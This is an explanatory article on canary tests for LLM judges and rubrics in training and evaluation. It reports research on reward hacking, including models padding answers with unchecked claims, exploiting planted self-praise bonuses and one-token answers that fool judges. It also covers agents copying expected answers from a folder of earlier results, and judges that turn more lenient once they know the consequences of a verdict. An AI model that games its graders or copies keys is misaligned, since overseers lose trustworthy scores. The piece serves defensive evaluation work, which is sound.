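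Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not properly validated the rubric against human judgment, and they plan a study in which people rate conversations. Their existing evidence comes from 65 real conversations in which the person giving support rated the relevance of their own replies. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores was 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure less affected by ties. Among the 10 conversations in the judge's lowest-scoring group, the correlation was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.67. A bluff should get a low score, but the evidence that people would agree with the judge is weakest for low scores.

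## Which kinds of manipulation does the test miss?

A canary test can miss a weakness in the rubric that a model finds during training or that a later edit introduces. It can also miss influences on the judge that are unrelated to the answer's claims. It does not catch a system that copies correct answers from a stolen key, because the test only checks whether the rubric rewards wrong answers. Each of these gaps needs a different check.

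### Weaknesses that training finds

Each bluff tests one guess at a weakness, while training samples many answers and reinforces those that score well. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers exploits some loophole. Ten bluffs no better than random answers would have a 0.1% chance of including one that exploits it. Five passes through 12,519 prompts, as in the medical experiment below, produce at least 62,595 answers, and about six of those would exploit the loophole. A skilled tester does better than chance but still has to think of the weakness.

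*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how far this can go. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Within each field, they changed only the judge that supplied the training scores, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three newer models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to Qwen's answers to 300 test questions. Their scores were not used in training.

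The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three outside judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

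The stronger judge reduced the hacking a lot but didn't eliminate it. HealthBench, which the researchers didn't use in training, showed a similar difference. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong judge it was still rising at the end.

A test before training would have shown that GPT-4o-mini was the worse judge, but not how much worse it would become. On answers from the untrained model, it gave undeserved credit about twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and 3.6 times as often in science. Over the training runs, it did so about seven times as often. The definitions of undeserved credit differ slightly between the two comparisons, but we would expect the gap to widen if training pushes the model toward answers that the judge wrongly credits.

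A strong judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02).

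The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model learned to include it. It met 42.5% of these presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, while its success on absence-based criteria, which reward leaving something out, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

A rubric like this could easily pass a canary test. If a bluff gets a required fact wrong, a strong judge marks that criterion unmet. The trained model instead states more of the required facts and adds other claims that no criterion covers, some of them false. Only a bluff that did the same would expose the problem, and a tester may not think to write one before seeing the trained model's answers.

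The size of this effect is uncertain. The outside judges are also language models, and their main complaint was about length, which some readers would mind less. The researchers also trained only one model in each of the four main set-ups. But the judges without the rubric preferred the original model in all four, and the fall in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste.

The most direct check is to have a second judge compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric. Two language models may share a fault, so people should also grade a held-out sample, meaning answers that nobody uses to train the model or tune the rubric.

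Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap tends to narrow as the model learns the rubric's criteria. It stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of when the outside judges' scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores rose almost to the end of training. But the outside judges also used the rubric, so the measure probably can't detect when the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

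### Watching a training run

Researchers can't easily tell when hacking starts if they don't know the judge's weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted the weaknesses themselves. They chose a feature (certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or praise for itself) and added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer that had it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each bonus on two sets of tasks, and recorded the score with and without the bonus.

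The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because training then reinforced the feature and answer quality together. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while ordinary training raised it to 47.4.

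A canary test could find this weakness quickly if the tester added self-praise to one of two otherwise identical answers. But the test wouldn't show whether a model in training would exploit the weakness, and in two of the eight runs the model never did. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known hacking patterns a model exploits when it trains against a given judge.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the hacking from the training logs. They gave a language model tools for searching and analysing the logs, but no information about the bonuses. This monitoring agent found the hacking in all six runs, and its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which analysed each step separately, missed three of the six. Giving one of them the scores didn't help.

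The agent seems to detect hacking because it can compare answers over time. A single self-praising answer may just look odd, but a steady increase in self-praise over several hundred steps is much more suspicious. All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted weakness, while a real judge may have many.

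### Why an old bluff loses value

If the judge and the rubric stay the same, an old bluff should keep getting roughly the same score, even as the models being evaluated change. A developer can therefore take reassurance from a low score long after those models have learned a different way to fool the judge.

Wahi describes this happening without any training. An automated system that was rewriting the instructions for a contract-review program found that the judge favoured explanations with certain vocabulary, and added an instruction to use that vocabulary in every explanation. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the program was no better at finding faulty clauses. Nobody had changed the judge, so a bluff that missed a faulty clause would have scored the same before and after the rewriting.

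A bluff also becomes less useful as a test once developers repair the rubric against it, because other errors may still get through. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found a similar problem in command-line tasks. Models asked to cheat succeeded on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), often in several different ways on the same task, so blocking one way could leave others open. If the bluffs become public, a judge may also recognise them from its training data. It makes sense to keep some bluffs private and write new ones regularly.

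Held-out cases help, but they can still miss manipulation if the same judge scores them. In one of Wahi's projects, automatically rewriting the instructions raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. This suggests that the new instructions weren't just fitted to the 81 cases. But adding vocabulary that the judge scores highly would probably raise both rates too, so people need to grade the held-out answers to detect that kind of manipulation.

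The human-graded sample also needs renewing. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people because users start asking different things or the rules for a good answer change.

### Edits that pass validation

People often edit a rubric to remove an ambiguity or fix a fault, then check the new version on a benchmark of answers that people have already compared. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026; also presented as *When Rubrics Backfire*) shows that this check can miss serious damage. In the paper's worst case, a judge had to pick the less harmful of two answers. After natural-looking edits to the rubric, its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark, but on another dataset it fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

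Reading the rubrics would probably not have revealed the damage. In blind comparisons, people and language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals.

The researchers deliberately searched for edits that cause this kind of damage, so the 27.9 points are a poor guide to what happens by accident. When they tuned rubrics only to do well on the benchmark, the same judge's accuracy on the other datasets ranged from 2.4 points higher to 4.7 points lower. Rubrics they generated without feedback lowered it by 2.1 to 4.7 points. But someone who looked only at the benchmark would have had little reason to suspect the worst edit.

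The damage can also spread to models trained on the judge's preferences. Ding and colleagues trained models on preferences from judges with either the original or the edited rubric. The edited-rubric models won only 24% to 43% of comparisons with the original-rubric models.

Whether a fixed set of bluffs would detect an edit depends on what the edit changes. In one of Wahi's early systems, an automatic editor replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped returning ratings in the expected form, so the software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder rubric. Any bluff would have exposed the failure, because it would have received the same score as the honest baseline.

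Subtler edits are harder to catch. In one example from Ding and colleagues, the edited safety rubric treats not engaging as the safest response, so it favours refusals even to harmless questions. A dangerous bluff would still get a low score, so the test would miss the edit unless the tester included a needless refusal. Another edited rubric favours short answers, and a model trained on its verdicts replied with a single token (a word or part of one) where a brief explanation would have been better. A bluff of the same length as the honest baseline can't reveal this, because the preference affects both answers equally. Matching the two answers is good practice when testing for a factual error, but it hides changes in how the rubric scores any feature the tester has matched.

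The closest evidence on what fixed bluffs miss comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which studied rubrics for reports with both planted and unplanned flaws. After language models revised one set of rubrics, the judge still caught all 60 planted flaws it had caught before, but it missed some unplanned flaws it had previously caught. Bluffs are also planted flaws, so a rubric could easily keep passing a bluff test after a revision that makes the judge miss unplanned flaws.

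Revising another set of rubrics made them too strict. The originals passed 35 of 36 correct reports, but after a Claude Opus model revised them freely, they passed 2 in one attempt and 4 in another. Most of the additions required a report to recommend remedies. The revised rubrics also caught as many as 91.7% of the unplanned flaws, compared with none before, so the change would have looked like an improvement in a test with only bad reports.

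Tests written by a model didn't help either. In a separate experiment, a model tried to repair a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. It wrote 72 test reports with the verdicts it expected, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of them in every round. After three rounds, the pass rate for correct reports was still 5.6%. The model had apparently built the same misunderstanding into its tests.

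A regression test checks for this gap by rerunning a fixed set of cases after every change and comparing the results with earlier ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a compact set that includes previous failures and rerunning it whenever the model or the prompt template changes. For a rubric, the set should also include correct answers, needless refusals and ordinary answers that people have graded.

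These cases need to come from the domain where the judge will be used. When Ding and colleagues required edited rubrics to pass a second benchmark, the loss on one dataset fell from 9.5 to 4.3 points, but the 27.9-point loss did not change. A majority vote of three judges reduced the 27.9-point loss only to 25.7.

A new judge also needs a regression test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends having it score a fixed set of familiar cases before it scores anything important. If all the scores have shifted in the same way, correcting for the shift may be enough. If the ranking has changed, the old answers need rescoring. If the judge can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, nobody should use it for that task.

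A provider can also update a model without changing its name. To check for this, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had each judge score the same 12 essays at the beginning, middle and end of the study. It found no sign of such an update, but the check is small enough to be worth copying.

### Influences other than the answer's claims

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that judges can become more lenient when they know what will follow from their verdict. They can do this without mentioning it in their reasoning, so reading their explanations is not an adequate substitute for testing. A canary test in a neutral setting wouldn't reveal the problem either, because this manipulation changes the judge's instructions and leaves the bluff the same. This is another reason to remove any mention of consequences from the judge's ordinary instructions and then run the test with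 those instructions.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges often accepted answers with almost no content, even when they had the correct answer for comparison. An ordinary bluff doesn't test for this because it makes a definite claim that the judge can reject. The empty answers described earlier do test for it, so the tester should keep them in the regression set. It also helps to have people read some of the shortest high-scoring answers, which may show a pattern that nobody thought to test.

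### Stolen answer keys

If a system has copied from the answer key, the judge is right to accept its answers. The score is still misleading because the system may be unable to do the work without the key.

Wahi discovered such a case by accident. One of 47 contract-review cases had a faulty key, which required the system to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases. The systems were copying the expected answers from a folder of earlier results. When Wahi removed the old results and the system's tools, the pass rate fell to 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, runs with access to the keys all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

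Wahi now deliberately plants cases with wrong answer keys and calls them canary cases. No honest system should pass one, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating and triggers an investigation. These cases check whether the system somehow has access to the answer key, whereas a rubric canary test plants a wrong answer to check the judge's rubric.

Checking the canary case itself is better than waiting for a perfect total. A system might copy the key for the canary case but fail an ordinary case for some other reason, such as a formatting error. Its total of 46 out of 47 would not trigger the alarm, but its answer to the canary case would still reveal the copying.

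Selective cheating is harder to detect because a system that copies only some answers may never copy the one for the canary case. If it copies 10 of 47 answers at random, it has a 21% chance of including a single canary case. With three canary cases among the 47, the chance that it copies at least one rises to 52%. More canary cases help against random copying, but not against a system that recognises them and fails them on purpose. Wahi acknowledges this possibility but hasn't observed it.

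It is more reliable to isolate the keys so that the system can't reach them while it works. That means running it in a clean environment without cached results and giving it only the tools the task requires. Private bluffs and held-out human grades need the same isolation, because they lose their value if an optimiser can read them. Isolation also stops a selective cheat, but only if the tester has closed every route to the key. Canary cases are still worth planting because they can reveal a leak through a route nobody knew about.
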